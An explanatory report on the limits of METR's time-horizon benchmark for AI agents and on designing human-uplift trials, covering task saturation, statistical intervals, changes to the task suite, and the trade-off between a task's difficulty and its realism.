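METR's time-horizon suite is a large set of software tasks that range in difficulty. AI agents attempt the tasks alone, so the suite measures the agents and not human uplift. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it, then fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's successes and failures. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

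The method needs tasks on both sides of that point. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on its ability. The estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

METR (2026) had already added longer tasks in January 2026, enlarging the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The suite was still weak at the long end, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

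Models soon reached the upper limit of this task set too. In May 2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That month METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

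If a model solves all five of the longest tasks, the 95 percent interval for its success rate on tasks like them runs from 48 to 100 percent, so METR could not be sure that the model would solve even half of such tasks. METR runs each task six times, but repeated runs of the same five tasks provide little information about other long tasks. GPT-5, for instance, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

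In March, METR (2026) reported that its curve is also very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. It found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Liu and colleagues found that it tracks difficulty for AI models closely overall, with each extra unit of difficulty corresponding to about 2.3 times as much human time. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. It rises much more from 30 minutes to five hours than from 3 to 30 minutes, though both are tenfold increases. A designer who chose tasks of 3, 10 and 30 minutes for a range of difficulty might end up with three tasks that are about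 equally hard for an AI. Piloting the tasks would reveal this.

### Resetting the difficulty as models and users improve

A well-chosen difficulty does not stay suitable, because better models push the treated arm's scores towards the ceiling. The control arm's scores change too, as ordinary software gains AI features and people get used to working with it. One of the experts said that if a trial were repeated with the same people six months later, the world would have changed. The same expert warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point shifts so gradually that nobody notices how much abilities have changed.

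METR extended its task suite again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended.

Each extension of the task suite makes comparisons over time harder. When METR enlarged the suite in January, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Its estimate of how long horizons had taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributed the revisions mainly to the new tasks and to random variation, and thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. A reader comparing one model's old estimate with another's new one could mistake the change of tasks for progress.

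METR could at least rerun 14 of its 33 earlier models. Uplift studies rarely have this option, because each new comparison needs new participants. The usual solution in testing is to use the old and new tasks side by side for one round. Suppose 60 percent of aided people complete a task in the first year and 90 percent in the second. The researchers therefore introduce a harder task, which 50 percent complete in the second year and 80 percent in the third. The odds of success rise sixfold on the old task and fourfold on the new one, or 24-fold in total. On the old task alone, the same progress would appear as a rise from 60 to 97 percent, with only seven points of it in the third year.

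The link is imprecise, however. If each of the four success rates comes from a separate group of 100 people, the interval for the 24-fold increase runs from about 9 to 65. The link also holds only if a given improvement multiplies the odds equally on both tasks. And the second year costs more, because the researchers have to run a task they already know is too easy.

The experts saw large economies of scale in having several organisations contribute tasks to a shared library. If five teams each piloted the same task with ten similar people under the same conditions, they would have a baseline from 50 people. But a widely shared task is more likely to leak to participants or into a model's training data. METR makes only about 15 percent of its suite public. Teams working on dangerous biology would need to restrict access even further, and all teams would have to update the baselines as people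 and tools change.

### Sensitivity against realism

Adjusting a task until 40 percent of people can do it makes an effect easier to detect, but it may also remove what made the task worth studying. One expert, describing a cybersecurity study, said that if the tasks are not realistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of researchers who use simple, routine coding exercises and then draw conclusions about software engineering in general.

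Witkin makes the same complaint about METR's suite in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are too contrived to reveal much about real work. He cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with and few limits on resources. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

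Keeping the task realistic makes most sense when the decision concerns the full, hard task, because finding no successes can then answer the question. If 59 aided people attempt it and none succeed, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 5 percent. They don't need a control arm for this, and an easier task would reveal less about the full one.

A realistic task with scores at the floor gives no warning before a capability arrives. METR's November update included an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of them useful. The test was realistic and the result informative, but a count of useful designs would be zero both for a model that came close to producing one and for a model that did not. Full realism is also rarely possible. Another expert pointed out that misuse studies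 have to restrict people to particular routes to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

Researchers can report results for both the steps and the full task. They would register the full task as the main outcome if they want to know whether people can already do something dangerous, or the steps if they want to know how soon people might be able to. Readers could interpret the combinations of results roughly as follows.

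| Steps | Full task | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Aided people do better | Near zero in both arms | The AI helps with part of the work, and something else still blocks completion |
| Little difference, measured precisely | Near zero in both arms | The AI adds little on the steps measured |
| Aided people do better | Aided people do better | The help carries through to the result |
| Little difference | Aided people do better | The steps missed what mattered, or chance produced the gap |

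When the steps of a task are tested separately, researchers cannot multiply the success rates to predict success on the full task, because able people tend to succeed at several steps. Someone who starts the third step with fresh materials also avoids the effects of mistakes they would have made in the first two. The study therefore has to include the full task, even when researchers expect everyone to fail it.
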